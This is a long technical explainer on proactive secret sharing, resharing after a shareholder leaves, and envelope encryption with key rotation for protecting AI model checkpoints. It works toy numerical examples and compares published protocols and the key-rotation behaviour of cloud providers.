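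A safe changeover therefore has a fixed order. In Sharma and Srivastava's design, the servers keep using the old shares until they all agree on the same new commitments, and only then activate the new shares and erase the old ones. Five people who refresh a root key once a year could also test the new shares by unwrapping a data key before they erase anything. A break-in before the erasure would reveal both the old and the new share, but a delay of a few hours is a small risk compared with losing the key.

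### Shareholders who are slow or offline

If a refresh must wait for every shareholder, a compromised one can block it by staying silent. Herzberg and colleagues assume a common clock, so shareholders can treat anyone who misses a deadline as faulty. An attacker who can delay messages might then make honest shareholders look faulty.

APSS (asynchronous proactive secret sharing), which Lidong Zhou, Fred Schneider and Robbert van Renesse published in 2005, works without deadlines. It gives several servers a copy of each piece of the secret. With four servers, the secret is the sum of four pieces and each server gets all but one, so any two servers together can compute the secret but one alone cannot. In a refresh, the servers split every old piece into four random parts. The first new piece is the sum of the first parts of all the old pieces, the second is the sum of the second parts, and so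 on, so the total stays the same. Any server that has a piece can split it, so the refresh never depends on one particular machine. Servers keep their old pieces until they know that enough others have the new ones.

An epoch in APSS ends when the servers finish the refresh, however long that takes. An attacker who slows the network can't trick honest servers into giving up on one another, but does gain more time to break into them. The protocol also needs more servers. If two of five servers may be compromised, a server can count on only three replies, and two of those may be false. APSS therefore requires more than three times as many servers as the attacker can control: four to tolerate one compromised server and seven to tolerate two. With seven servers, the secret consists of 21 pieces, and each server stores 15 of them.

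A shareholder, such as a device in a vault, may also be offline on purpose. In *Refresh When You Wake Up*, Kondi, Magri and colleagues (2019) asked whether the minimum number of shareholders needed to use a key could also refresh its shares, with the others catching up later. All honest shareholders, including those who were offline, would have to reach the same decision on whether to erase their old shares. Kondi and colleagues call this unanimous erasure.

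"Refresh When You Wake Up: Proactive Threshold Wallets with Offline Devices" gives a way to refresh shares while some devices are offline, for wallets in which any two devices can sign. Two devices agree on the change to the shares while they sign a transaction, and every device can treat the change as final once the signature appears on the blockchain. This added 14% to the computation in one existing signing scheme and 24% in another.

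They proved it impossible for higher thresholds. *Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices*, a talk on the same work, sketches the argument for a threshold of three among four shareholders. Shareholders 1, 2 and 3 refresh the key while shareholder 4 is offline, and an attacker may control any two of the four. If the attacker controls shareholders 2 and 3, those two can follow the protocol and then stop responding. Shareholder 1 sees a successful refresh and erases its old share, so shareholder 4 must be able to catch up using only what shareholder 1 knows.

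Now suppose the attacker controls shareholders 1 and 4 instead. The attacker can use what those two hold to calculate shareholder 4's new share, and still has that share after being removed from shareholder 4. The attacker then stays in shareholder 1, breaks into shareholder 2, and has three shares. In the running example, three shareholders can unwrap the data key, but if two of them might be compromised, those three alone cannot safely refresh the root key and leave the others to catch up.

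### Removing the intruder first

An intruder who is still inside a shareholder's machine during a refresh can read the new share. The commitment checks catch a machine that deals wrong values, but they may not reveal an intruder who only reads, because the machine still follows the protocol correctly. In the model that Nikov and colleagues use, a reboot removes an intruder once someone detects it. An intruder who only reads may never be detected, so it is safer to reinstall every shareholder's machine before each refresh, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

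Reinstalling a machine from its own disk can bring the intruder back, and a central server that supplies software to all five machines gives an attacker a way to infect them all. If reinstalling a machine also wipes its share, the other machines must rebuild the share, which takes three intact shares, so the developer can wipe at most two machines at a time. Reinstallation does not stop a bribed employee, who receives every new share along with the honest shareholders until the developer removes that person from the group.

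### Too many break-ins in one epoch

A break-in during a refresh counts toward the limit of two compromised shareholders in both neighboring epochs. Suppose an attacker steals shares 1 and 2, which are 63 and 3, leaves both machines, and then breaks into shareholder 3 during the next refresh. Shareholder 3 still has its old share, 56, which completes the old set and gives the attacker the root key. If that break-in counted only toward the new epoch, the attacker would have obtained the key without exceeding the limit in either epoch. Nikov and colleagues found this problem with a looser way of counting that they had proposed in earlier work. They concluded that, in the worst case, an attacker may compromise no more than two shareholders in any two consecutive epochs combined.

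A short refresh makes such a break-in less likely, but information can also leak without a full break-in. *Leakage-Resilient Computation via Matrix Refreshing* (2026) studies two parties that refresh a shared secret while an attacker learns something about each party's data. The leakage from each party can depend on its old share, its new share and the random values that connect them, because the party holds all of these until the refresh ends. The attacker can use what leaked in one refresh to choose what to look for in the next.

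An attacker who stays within the limit can still win if the refresh messages reveal too much. The commitments that Herzberg and colleagues use to check the dealers rely on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. Stinson and Wei wanted a scheme that would resist even unlimited computing power, so they had each dealer broadcast part of its refresh data openly. Nikov and colleagues explain why that was a mistake. In the running example, it is like publishing the sum of the dealers' polynomials, 20x + 31x². This lets anyone check that the sum has no constant term, but it also lets them set x = 3 and get 339, or 48 modulo 97, which is what shareholder 3 adds to its share. A thief who has the old share, 56, can then calculate the new one without breaking in again.

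D'Arco and Stinson discovered this attack and proposed two repairs. Nikov and colleagues describe attacks on both. The first repair left the same leak in another part of the share. In the second, each shareholder kept a running total of past refreshes to use in later checks. An intruder could use that total to undo every refresh and recover the share from the first epoch, even though the shareholder had erased it.

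Nikov and colleagues found a version that resists these attacks but tolerates fewer compromised shareholders. With three-of-five sharing, it tolerates one instead of two. They also broke two schemes that refresh by resharing each share instead of adding shares of zero. All these schemes are secure against an attacker who stays with the same shareholders, so a proof for that case does little to show that refresh is secure. The attacks do not work on Herzberg and colleagues' commitment-based protocol, which is the better choice for a root key unless the developer needs protection against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

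With a threshold of three among five, an attacker who controls a majority of shareholders already has the key. A developer more worried about theft could require four shares, so that three compromised shareholders would not be enough. Refresh is harder in that case because, until 2016, every known protocol needed an honest majority to keep the key secret. *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) presented the first that did not. Its traffic grows with the fourth power of the number of shareholders, but is still small with five.

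The greater drawback is reduced reliability. Dolev and colleagues' protocol can withstand a majority of intruders who only read data and still repair lost shares. Another version also handles intruders who actively cheat, as long as they make up fewer than half of the shareholders, even when all the intruders together form a majority. But this version doesn't guarantee that the refresh finishes. A four-of-five split also makes accidental loss more likely, because the checkpoint becomes unreadable after two shares are lost instead of three.

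## How is a departed shareholder cut off?

Suppose shareholder 5 leaves the company and a colleague joins as shareholder 6. Nobody can make shareholder 5 forget their share, the number 18, so the developer has to make that share useless while giving shareholder 6 one that works.

Two simple ways of replacing shareholder 5 with shareholder 6 fail. Shareholder 5 could hand over its share, but then both of them would know it. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) points out a second danger in such handovers. An attacker who reads shares 1 and 2 before the change and breaks into shareholder 6's machine after it has three matching shares, without ever compromising more than two members of either group. The second way is for the remaining shareholders to use the repair procedure for lost shares to compute a sixth point on their quadratic, which is 92. Shareholder 6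 would then have its own share, but shareholder 5's share, 18, would still work.

A refresh that leaves out shareholder 5 cuts it off, but only four shares remain, so the developer can lose just one more and still recover the key. Resharing solves both problems in one step by moving the same key to a new set of shareholders. It can also change the threshold.

### Splitting each share again

The basic protocol comes from Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*. With a threshold of three, it works like this:

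1. Three of the current shareholders act as dealers. Each one treats its own share as a secret and picks a random quadratic with that share as the constant term.
2. Each dealer sends every member of the new group the value of its quadratic at that member's number.
3. Each member of the new group multiplies the three values it receives by fixed weights and adds them up. The result is its new share.
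4. The old shareholders erase their old shares and the values they dealt.

If dealer i has the share sᵢ and picks the quadratic gᵢ(x) = sᵢ + aᵢx + cᵢx², the new share of member j is

s′ⱼ = b₁g₁(j) + b₂g₂(j) + b₃g₃(j).

The weight bᵢ is the product of l/(l − i) over the other two dealers l. For dealers 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 3, −3 and 1, the same ones that recover the root key from their shares. Combining the three constant terms with these weights therefore gives the key, so the combined quadratic has the key as its constant term.

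After the refresh, shareholders 1, 2 and 3 hold 17, 70 and 7. The table shows the quadratics they pick and the values they deal, modulo 97.

| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder 1: 17 + x + 2x² | 20 | 27 | 38 | 53 | 95 |
| Shareholder 2: 70 + 4x + x² | 75 | 82 | 91 | 5 | 33 |
| Shareholder 3: 7 + 2x + 6x² | 15 | 35 | 67 | 14 | 41 |
| New share | 44 | 64 | 5 | 61 | 33 |

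Shareholder 6, for instance, computes 3 × 95 − 3 × 33 + 41 = 227, which is 33 modulo 97. The new shares lie on the polynomial 42 + 90x + 9x², which no shareholder ever sees. Shareholder 4 deals nothing but still gets a new share.

Shareholder 5 still has 18. To combine it with shares 1 and 2, an attacker would use the weights 5/2, −5/3 and 1/6, which are 51, 63 and 81 modulo 97. With the new shares, 44 and 64, the result is 51 × 44 + 63 × 64 + 81 × 18 = 7,734, or 71 modulo 97, which is the wrong key. With the old shares, 17 and 70, the result is 6,735, or 42 modulo 97, which is the correct key. The departed shareholder's share is therefore useless only if the others have erased their old shares.

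### A dealer who reshares the wrong number

New shareholders can check the values they receive against Feldman's commitments, as in a refresh, but *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems* (Wong, Wang and Wing, 2002) showed that this check is not enough. The commitments prove that a dealer's values all lie on one quadratic, but not that the quadratic's constant term is the dealer's real share. If shareholder 3 reshared 8 instead of 7, every value would pass the check, and the new group would hold consistent shares of the wrong secret, 43.

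Wong and his co-authors added a second check. All shareholders keep g raised to the power of the root key and pass it to the newcomers. In the toy example, with g = 16 and the prime 389, that number is 25. The dealers publish 16 raised to the power of each of their shares, which gives 370, 369 and 171. Because the weights are 3, −3 and 1, 370³ × 171 must equal 25 × 369³ modulo 389, and both are 335. If shareholder 3 reshared 8 instead of its real share, it would have to publish 13 instead of 171. The left side would then be 303, and the check would fail. Sharma and Srivastava catch the same fault by making each dealer prove that it reshared its certified share.

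But shareholder 6 was not there when the developer first split the key, so it has to learn the number 25 from people who might be lying. If the three dealers disagree, the newcomers know that someone is cheating but not who, since two of the three may be dishonest, so they have to start again with a different three. With two cheats among five potential dealers, nine of the ten possible trios include a cheat, so the group may have to restart up to nine times.

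A developer can avoid this by keeping a signed record of the number somewhere every newcomer trusts. But like Feldman's commitments, such a record would expose the root key to a future quantum computer. Wong and colleagues also assume that all members of the new group are honest, because the protocol stops if even one of them reports a failure.

### Former shareholders who pool their shares

Wong and colleagues proved that two old shares and two new ones are not enough to determine the key. Former shareholders can therefore recover it together only if three of them kept shares from the same epoch. Without resharing, all shares belong to one epoch, so any three former shareholders who kept theirs could recover the key.

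Suppose one of the five shareholders leaves each year, and the developer gives each replacement another point on the same quadratic. The last column below assumes that every shareholder, past or present, has a 5% chance of losing or selling their share, independently of the others.

| Years without resharing | Working shares | Trios that can rebuild the key | Trios of former shareholders only | Chance that an attacker gets three shares |
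|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.12% |
| 3 | 8 | 56 | 1 | 0.58% |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 15 | 455 | 120 | 3.6% |

After three years, three former employees can rebuild the root key without help from current staff. After ten, any three of fifteen people can rebuild it, instead of any three of five. Letting each replacement inherit the leaver's share is only somewhat better. There would still be only five different shares, but if departures were spread evenly, three people would know each share after ten years, and 270 different groups of three could rebuild the key.

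Resharing after every departure prevents this, provided that the people who stay erase their old shares, since they may leave later too. Suppose shareholder 5 leaves in the first year, shareholder 4 in the second and shareholder 3 in the third, with a resharing each time. If shareholders 3 and 4 kept copies of the shares they held before shareholder 5 left, the three can still compute the key in the fourth year, despite the resharings. Shareholders therefore have to erase their old shares at each resharing, while they still work for the developer and have a reason to cooperate.

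Desmedt and Jajodia worked out how many shareholders must erase their data. In three-of-five sharing, three must do so, which leaves at most two old shares. Nobody can rely on the departing shareholder to erase anything, so the three must come from the four who stay. They must also erase the values they dealt, since any three values from one dealer reveal that dealer's old share.

If three shareholders leave before the next resharing, for example in a round of layoffs, they together hold enough shares to rebuild the root key, and only a new root key helps. That is a good reason to reshare as soon as someone leaves instead of waiting for the yearly refresh.

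### A leaver who refuses to help or cannot be found

Resharing needs three dealers, and the leaver doesn't have to be one of them, so a shareholder who resigns in anger, dies or disappears can't block it. The others reshare without that person and treat the missing share as if an attacker had it. If the departure is planned, the developer can reshare before the last working day, while the leaver can still act as a dealer if someone else is away. A dealer learns nothing about the new shares beyond the values they send.

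This works as long as three shareholders remain. The International Association for Cryptologic Research had no trustee to spare in its 2025 election. Three trustees each held part of the key that decrypted the votes, and decryption required all three parts. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, on Schneier on Security, reports that one trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his part. The other two could not decrypt the result, nor could they reshare the key, because resharing takes as many shareholders as decryption does. According to the journalist Turner, the association annulled the election, replaced Yung with Michel Abdalla and adopted a two-of-three threshold for the rerun.

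### Changing the threshold

If nobody replaces shareholder 5, the developer has to decide whether to keep requiring three shareholders now that only four remain. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at half the number of shareholders, rounded up, which gives three for a group of five but only two for a group of four. They do this to keep the secret available even when as many shareholders are faulty as the scheme can tolerate. Theft may be the greater worry for model weights, in which case the developer might keep the threshold at three and find a replacement soon.

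Resharing can produce any threshold. To change it, the dealers pick polynomials of a different degree, such as straight lines for a threshold of two or cubics for four. The new group must check that the number of commitments matches the new threshold. The old threshold determines how many dealers are needed, so three are still enough.

Refreshing by adding zero is less flexible because it can't reliably lower the threshold. Adding a random cubic raises the threshold from three to four, but lowering it from three requires removing an x² term that no shareholder knows. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gets around this with virtual shareholders whose shares are public. The old group creates two of them for each reduction of one in the threshold. Since everyone knows those shares, rebuilding the key takes fewer secret ones.

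A developer might change the threshold because its view of the danger has changed. Schultz, Liskov and Liskov (2007), in *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing*, give the example of a newly discovered flaw in Windows, which might justify a higher threshold until Microsoft fixes it. Desmedt and Jajodia consider an attacker who has permanently taken over some shareholders and is about to take over more. Raising the threshold means the attacker needs more of the new shares, but three shares from before the change still give the root key.

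### Protocols for groups that change often

When the shareholders are machines, a break-in can be a reason to replace one. Schultz and colleagues recommend moving the shares to fresh machines, because rebooting the old machine does not undo the theft of its encryption key, and wiping it leaves the group with one fewer shareholder. Their protocol, MPSS, can move shares over networks where messages arrive late. It adds a polynomial with a zero constant term, as an ordinary refresh does, plus further polynomials that hide the new shares from the old group. Wong and colleagues' earlier method can require restarting the protocol, and in the worst case the number of restarts grows exponentially with the size of the group. MPSS was the first such protocol to avoid these restarts.

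Replacing the whole group makes break-ins simpler to count, because no machine holds shares from both epochs and so no break-in has to count twice. Hemenway Falk and colleagues note that designers then usually assume the attacker can control up to the limit in each group.

In three-of-five sharing, an attacker could hold two old shares and two new ones. CHURP, the protocol by Maram and colleagues, guards against this by temporarily requiring five shares to recover the key. The new group refreshes the shares while that requirement is in place, then lowers it back to three. At least five members of the old group must take part to guarantee that the key can be handed over even if two of them cheat. A group of five that has already lost a member therefore can't guarantee the handover.

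CHURP's main advance was in efficiency. In Maram and colleagues' tests, a handover between groups of about 100 machines took 2.9 seconds within one region and 4.5 seconds across several continents. With 1,001 machines in one region, it took about three minutes. At 100 machines, CHURP sent 2.3 MB of data directly between machines, compared with 5.3 GB for MPSS. The gap depends on group size and would be negligible with five shareholders, who would exchange about 7 KB with CHURP and 34 KB with MPSS by Maram and colleagues' formulas.

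CHURP also relies on a blockchain, or some other shared bulletin board, so that everyone sees the same commitments. The blockchain network Oasis has a similar design for its key manager. New members publish a checksum to confirm that they have received their shares. If the checksums differ, the network discards the attempt. Otherwise, it announces the new group only once every confirmation has arrived, and the old members then delete their shares.

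Recent work has concentrated on networks that can't guarantee when messages will arrive, and it usually uses the protocol from *Long Live The Honey Badger* (Yurek, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) as the baseline. Hu, Liu and colleagues measured handovers of 1.9 to 8 seconds for groups of 4 to 64 in *Optimistic Asynchronous Dynamic-committee Proactive Secret Sharing* (2025). They estimate that their protocol sends 19 to 100 times less data than the baseline when everyone is honest and messages arrive promptly, and 8 to 14 times less in the worst case.

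*GoSSamer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses only hash functions and symmetric encryption, which should withstand quantum computers. The old and new groups first receive shares of the same random number, which nobody knows. Suppose the key is 42 and the random number is 30. The old group adds its shares of 30 to its shares of 42 and reveals the total, 72. Each new shareholder subtracts its share of 30 from 72, and the results are shares of 42. Before using the random number, the two groups compare a randomly weighted sum to confirm that they hold shares of the same one.

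In Xing and colleagues' tests, groups of 31 machines reshared 30,000 secrets in 71.8 seconds, while Yurek and colleagues' protocol took 1,418 seconds. That speed matters to a service that looks after thousands of customers' keys. A developer with one root key and five shareholders gains more from the post-quantum security of Xing and colleagues' protocol, because it leaves no record of g raised to the root key for a future quantum computer to attack. But the protocol tolerates only attackers who control less than a third of the group, which means one of the five shareholders instead of two.

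### When shareholders sign instead of entering shares

A developer could also set up a hardware security module to unwrap the data key whenever three of five shareholders sign an order. Ideally, the signature on each order would show which three signed, so that a rogue order could be traced to them. Cryptographers call this an accountable threshold signature. In the simplest version, each shareholder has their own signing key and an order carries three ordinary signatures.

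These separate keys cannot be refreshed in the usual way. *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) explains that someone who has stolen a signing key can sign in its owner's name for as long as the matching public key stays in use. In its remedy, all five shareholders jointly hold a master signing key, whose shares they can refresh without changing its public key. At the start of each epoch, they create new personal signing keys and certify them with the master key. An order then carries the epoch's public key, the certificate and the signatures.

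Boneh and colleagues distinguish two levels of protection against framing. At the stronger level, an attacker who wants to blame shareholders 1, 2 and 3 for an order must steal all three of their keys in the same epoch. At the weaker level, the attacker can steal the keys in different epochs, so the three are protected only if at least one of them was never compromised. The most efficient schemes reach only the weaker level. A slower construction reaches the stronger one, with overhead that depends on the number of possible signing groups. There are only ten such groups when any three of five shareholders can sign.

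Even at the stronger level, three keys stolen in one epoch work forever, because the public key never changes and the verifier can't check when a signature was made. Three departed shareholders with keys from the same epoch could likewise keep signing. Boneh and colleagues had in mind companies that look after digital assets, for which registering a new public key is expensive. A developer that controls its own module can delete shareholder 5's public key from the list of accepted signers, which is easier and cuts off that shareholder at once.

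### What the leaver saw

Resharing is the right response only if the leaver knew nothing more than a share, as with someone who entered a share directly into a hardware security module. Some organizations prefer to replace the key even then. PCI DSS, the security standard for payment-card data, calls for policies on replacing weakened keys. One of its examples, quoted in WithPCI's *3.7.5 Retirement, replacement, or destruction of cryptographic keys*, is when someone who knew a readable component of a key leaves or changes roles. The standard doesn't apply to model weights, but a shareholder who moves to another team also counts as a leaver, which is easy to overlook.

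Resharing does not cut off a leaver who saw the assembled root key, such as someone who watched three colleagues type their shares into an ordinary laptop, or who administered that laptop. The key is still 42 after any number of resharings. The developer must create a new root key, split it among the current shareholders, and rewrap every data key that the old one protected. If the leaver may also have copied a wrapped data key, the developer should assume that the leaver knows that data key too.

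If the departed shareholder saw the data key, the developer has to re-encrypt the file itself. This protects the weights only if the shareholder has no copy of the old ciphertext. Changing keys offers no protection if the shareholder took the unencrypted weights.

Many people in these last two groups were never shareholders. An engineer who ran the model, for example, may have had access to its decrypted weights without holding a share. To know what to do when someone leaves, the developer therefore needs a record of who was present each time the root key was used, which machine handled the key, and who had access to the decrypted files.

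## How does envelope encryption avoid rewriting the weights?

When someone who has seen the root key leaves, every checkpoint that depends on it has to move to a new root key. Envelope encryption makes this a small job because the root key encrypts only the 32-byte data key, not the weights.

### Writing, reading and rewrapping

A computer writes the 4 TB checkpoint in four steps:

1. It generates a random 32-byte data key.
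2. It encrypts the file with the data key.
3. It has the data key wrapped under the root key. AES Key Wrap, a common method, adds 8 bytes, so the result is 40 bytes long.
4. It stores those 40 bytes with the encrypted file and erases the plain data key.

To read the checkpoint, a computer fetches the 40 bytes, has them unwrapped, and decrypts the file with the data key. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, handles customers' checkpoints this way. According to AWS's *Encryption at rest for multi-turn reinforcement learning*, the AWS storage service requests a new data key when a training job writes a checkpoint and requests decryption of that key when a job reads the checkpoint. Each request names the job that produced the data, and the key service doesn't unwrap the data key if the name doesn't match.

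Rewrapping works as follows:

1. Fetch the 40-byte wrapped data key.
2. Unwrap it with the old root key.
3. Wrap the same data key under the new root key.
4. Store the new 40 bytes and check that they open the file, for instance by decrypting a small part of it.
5. Destroy the old root key, its shares and the old wrapped data key.

| Operation | Data read | Data written |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the checkpoint | 4 TB of weights | 4 TB of ciphertext, 40-byte wrapped data key |
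| Reading the checkpoint | 4 TB of ciphertext, 40-byte wrapped data key | Nothing |
| Rewrapping the data key | 40-byte wrapped data key | 40-byte wrapped data key |

A rewrap therefore replaces one byte in every hundred billion. *Key Rotation for Authenticated Encryption* (Everspaugh, Paterson and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that the work of a rewrap does not depend on the length of the file. A developer with a thousand checkpoints under one root key would replace 40 KB in total.

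### Why the file is encrypted in segments

The usual way to encrypt a file with AES is GCM, which also produces a 16-byte tag. Anyone with the key can use the tag to check that nobody has altered the data. However, GCM can't encrypt 4 TB in a single operation.

Each call to GCM takes a key and a nonce, a 12-byte number that must be different every time. GCM combines the nonce with a 32-bit counter and encrypts the result to get 16 random-looking bytes, which mask the first 16 bytes of the file. It then raises the counter by one for each following 16 bytes. A 32-bit counter has about 4.3 billion values, which is enough for just under 64 GiB, or 68.7 GB. If the counter started again, two parts of the file would have the same mask. An attacker could combine the two encrypted parts to cancel out the mask and learn how the weights in them differ.

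A 4 TB file therefore needs at least 59 calls. In practice, much smaller segments are better, because a computer shouldn't use decrypted data until it has checked the tag. At one gigabit per second, a 64 GiB segment takes about nine minutes to download before it can be checked, and a single damaged bit means downloading the whole segment again. A 64 MiB segment takes about half a second. At that size, the checkpoint has 59,605 segments, and their tags add just under 1 MB. Many machines can also load different segments at the same time.

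No two segments may use the same nonce with the same key. Günther (2025), in *AEAD Limits*, warns that even one repetition has serious consequences for both secrecy and protection against tampering. Since every checkpoint has its own data key, the simplest solution is to use the segment number as the nonce. But encrypting segment 12 again under the same key after its weights change would repeat the nonce, so the new version needs a new key or a new nonce.

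Random nonces would also work. The US standards agency NIST limits them to 2³² calls per key, or about 4.3 billion, to make accidental repeats unlikely, and the checkpoint uses only 59,605. One key can also safely encrypt far more than 4 TB. Mattsson, in *Planned revision of NIST SP 800-38D*, urged NIST to adopt the French security agency's limit, which works out to 2⁵⁹ blocks of 16 bytes for AES. The checkpoint has 250 billion blocks, so one key could encrypt 2.3 million such files before reaching that limit.

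The 64 GiB limit may eventually disappear. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments on SP 800-38D* (2026) proposes a variant called wGCM, which works on 32-byte blocks. It suggests a 64-bit counter, which would be more than enough to encrypt the whole checkpoint in one call. Segments would still be useful for checking data as it arrives.

### Keeping the segments in order

The tags show whether someone has altered a segment, but not whether all the segments are there and in the right order. Someone who controls the storage could swap segments 12 and 13, delete the last thousand, or insert a segment from another file encrypted under the same key. Every tag would still be valid unless the encryption also covered each segment's position.

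GCM can reveal moved or missing segments because its tag can also cover information outside the encrypted data. For each segment, the computer can include an identifier for the checkpoint, the segment number and the total number of segments. If someone moves segment 13 into position 12, the computer checks its tag using the number 12, and the check fails. If segments are missing from the end, the number of segments doesn't match the total.

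These checks don't detect someone who replaces the entire file and its wrapped data key with an older checkpoint, because the older set is complete and valid. The developer needs a separate record of which checkpoint is current.

### One data key or thousands

The developer can derive a separate key for each segment from a single data key. The computer feeds the data key and the segment number into a one-way function, which outputs the segment's key. Someone who steals the key to segment 12 can read that segment's 64 MiB, but cannot use it to compute the data key or the other segments' keys.

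Alternatively, the computer could generate 59,605 unrelated keys and wrap each one under the root key. The wrapped keys would take up 2.4 MB, and a rewrap would have to replace them all.

| | One data key, derived segment keys | A separate wrapped key per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped keys to store | 40 bytes | 2.4 MB |
| Unwrapping operations in a rewrap | 1 | 59,605 |
| Secret that opens the whole file without the root key | 32 bytes | 1.9 MB |
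| Replacing one segment's key | A holder of the data key can derive the new key too | The new key is unrelated to the old ones |

A hardware security module could unwrap 59,605 keys fairly quickly, but doing so would burden shareholders who have to cooperate on each one. Separate keys are useful if different machines need different parts of the file or the developer expects to re-encrypt individual segments. They add little when one system loads the whole model, since a thief who breaks into that system can copy 1.9 MB of keys almost as easily as one 32-byte key. For the checkpoint in the example, one data key with derived segment keys is the better choice.

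### Rewrapping with three of five shareholders

The simplest way to rewrap under split custody is to assemble the root key inside a hardware security module. Three shareholders enter their shares, as they would to read the checkpoint. The module unwraps the data key, generates a new root key, wraps the data key under it, and splits the new root key into five shares. It then erases everything it doesn't need to keep.

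The module briefly holds both root keys and the data key. Some cloud key services offer a similar operation for keys they hold themselves. For example, *Re-Encrypt*, from the European cloud provider Exoscale, describes how its service decrypts a wrapped data key and encrypts it again internally, so the decrypted key is never exposed to the customer's application.

The shareholders have to trust the module's software, because once it has the old root key, it could unwrap the data key of every checkpoint that depends on that root key, and the shareholders could not detect it. An intruder in the module while it holds the root key could do the same.

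The shareholders can avoid this by decrypting jointly, so that nobody ever assembles the root key. This usually requires public-key encryption, in which anyone can wrap a data key but only the shareholders can unwrap it. In the toy example, the root key is 42 and the matching public number is 16⁴², or 25 modulo 389. Suppose the data key is 55. To wrap it, a computer picks a random number, say 2, and calculates two values:

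- 16², which is 256
- 55 × 25², which is 143 modulo 389

The wrapped data key is the pair 256 and 143. To unwrap it, the shareholders need 236, which is both 25² and 256⁴² modulo 389. After the resharing that replaced shareholder 5, shareholders 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 44, 64 and 5. Each raises 256 to the power of its share, which gives 245, 302 and 216. Combining these with the usual weights of 3, −3 and 1 gives 245³ × 216 ÷ 302³, or 236 modulo 389. Dividing 143 by 236 then gives the data key, 55, because division modulo 389 means finding the number that gives 143 when multiplied by 236. The shareholders do all this without revealing their shares or calculating the shared secret, 42.

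Whoever combines the three results sees the data key, but a rewrap can avoid this. The shareholders first create a new root key together by running the refresh protocol with random constant terms instead of zeros. Each of the three then hides its result by multiplying it by a random power of the new public number. When someone combines the hidden results with 143, the old mask cancels out and a new one replaces it, so the data key is now wrapped under the new root key and nobody has seen it. Each shareholder also has to prove that it calculated its part correctly, because a wrong value would make the new wrapped key useless.

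| Method | What the rewrap exposes | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the root key | Both root keys and the data key | Inside the module |
| Joint decryption, then wrapping again | The data key | On the machine that combines the results |
| Joint rewrapping with hidden results | No key | Nowhere |

Public-key wrapping also makes it easier to save checkpoints. A training job may write a checkpoint every few hours, and it can wrap each new data key with the public key without involving the shareholders. A symmetric root key is used for both wrapping and unwrapping, so either the module has to keep it available or the shareholders have to take part in every save.

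The drawback, as with Feldman's commitments, is that a future quantum computer could compute the root key from the public number. Shareholders can avoid this problem by evaluating AES jointly, but that requires much more communication. A well-guarded module is simpler for a yearly rewrap, but joint decryption is worth the trouble if the developer doesn't want to trust any single machine with the root key.

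### What cloud providers do when a key is rotated

AWS, Google Cloud and Azure use envelope encryption for stored files. But when a customer rotates a key in one of these services, the old version of the key may still protect existing files.

Automatic rotation at AWS gives a key new secret material once a year by default, according to AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys*. The service keeps all the earlier material to decrypt whatever was encrypted with it. Rotation doesn't change the stored data or the data keys, and the documentation warns that it "will not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key." In separate guidance, AWS advises customers not to rotate these keys unless a regulation, contract or company policy requires it, because the old versions still work and so rotation adds no security.

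Google Cloud also keeps old key versions active and doesn't re-encrypt existing data, but it recommends regular rotation because someone who obtains one version of a key can then decrypt only the data encrypted while that version was in use. The disagreement is partly about which thefts are plausible. Rotation helps only against someone who extracts the secret material of a single version, which AWS designs its service to prevent, because an attacker who gains permission to use the key can use all its versions.

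Google's services handle existing data keys differently after a rotation. Some, such as the database Firestore, automatically rewrap them under the new key version, according to Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation*. Cloud Storage, where a developer would be most likely to keep a checkpoint, leaves existing files under the original key version.

Azure Storage has an extra layer, in which the customer's key wraps one encryption key for the whole storage account, according to Microsoft's *Customer-managed keys for Azure Storage encryption*. When the account switches to a new version of the customer's key, Azure rewraps the account key and leaves the files as they are. If automatic updates are on, Azure checks for a new version once a day, so the customer should wait 24 hours before disabling the old one. Other Azure services may take longer, according to Microsoft's *Configure cryptographic key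 auto-rotation in Azure Key Vault*. Microsoft also advises against deleting a retired key if older backups depend on it.

After a suspected compromise, rotating the key is not enough at any of the three providers. Google Cloud tells customers to disable the affected version and revoke access to it as soon as possible, but its *Re-encrypting data* puts re-encryption first, before disabling the old version or scheduling its destruction. A disabled version can't decrypt anything, including the data to be re-encrypted. Customers can re-enable it, so they could disable it at once to stop an attacker, then restore it briefly under tighter access rules to re-encrypt the data. Azure customers can also cut off access by disabling the key, which Microsoft says blocks reading and writing for everyone.

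### Changing the key of a stored file

Until recently, moving a file in Amazon's S3 storage to a different key meant reading and rewriting the whole file, and some of AWS's guidance still describes that method. In January 2026, AWS announced an operation that changes the key in place (*Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects*, 2026). It re-encrypts only the data key and typically finishes in milliseconds, whatever the file's size, according to AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data*. It also works on files in archive storage, which would otherwise take hours to retrieve. According to AWS's *Update object encryption*, one batch job can process up to 20 billion files.

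There are some restrictions that matter for checkpoints:

- The operation fails on files under a retention lock, which developers use to prevent anyone from deleting or changing a backup. The customer can remove some locks first, but not those in the strictest mode.
- If S3 keeps several versions of a file, the operation changes only the current one unless the customer names another.
- Replicas in other storage locations keep their old key until the customer updates them separately.
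- The operation doesn't support files encrypted with a key that the customer supplies with each request.

A developer could therefore see a successful result for the main copy of the checkpoint while an earlier version and a replica still depend on the old key.

Google doesn't offer an equivalent for individual files. According to Google Cloud's *Convert CSEK to CMEK*, programmers can't change a file's key directly and must rewrite the file. Google's servers do the rewriting, so the customer doesn't have to download the file. A large file may need several requests, which the customer has a week to complete, according to Google Cloud's *Objects*. Google Cloud recommends disabling the old key afterwards and checking the logs for failures. This is safer than destroying the key immediately, which would make any file the customer had overlooked permanently unreadable.

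Oracle's *Re-encrypting an Object Storage Bucket's Data Encryption Keys* describes a command that rewraps the data keys of all the files in a cloud storage container under the newest version of the customer's key.

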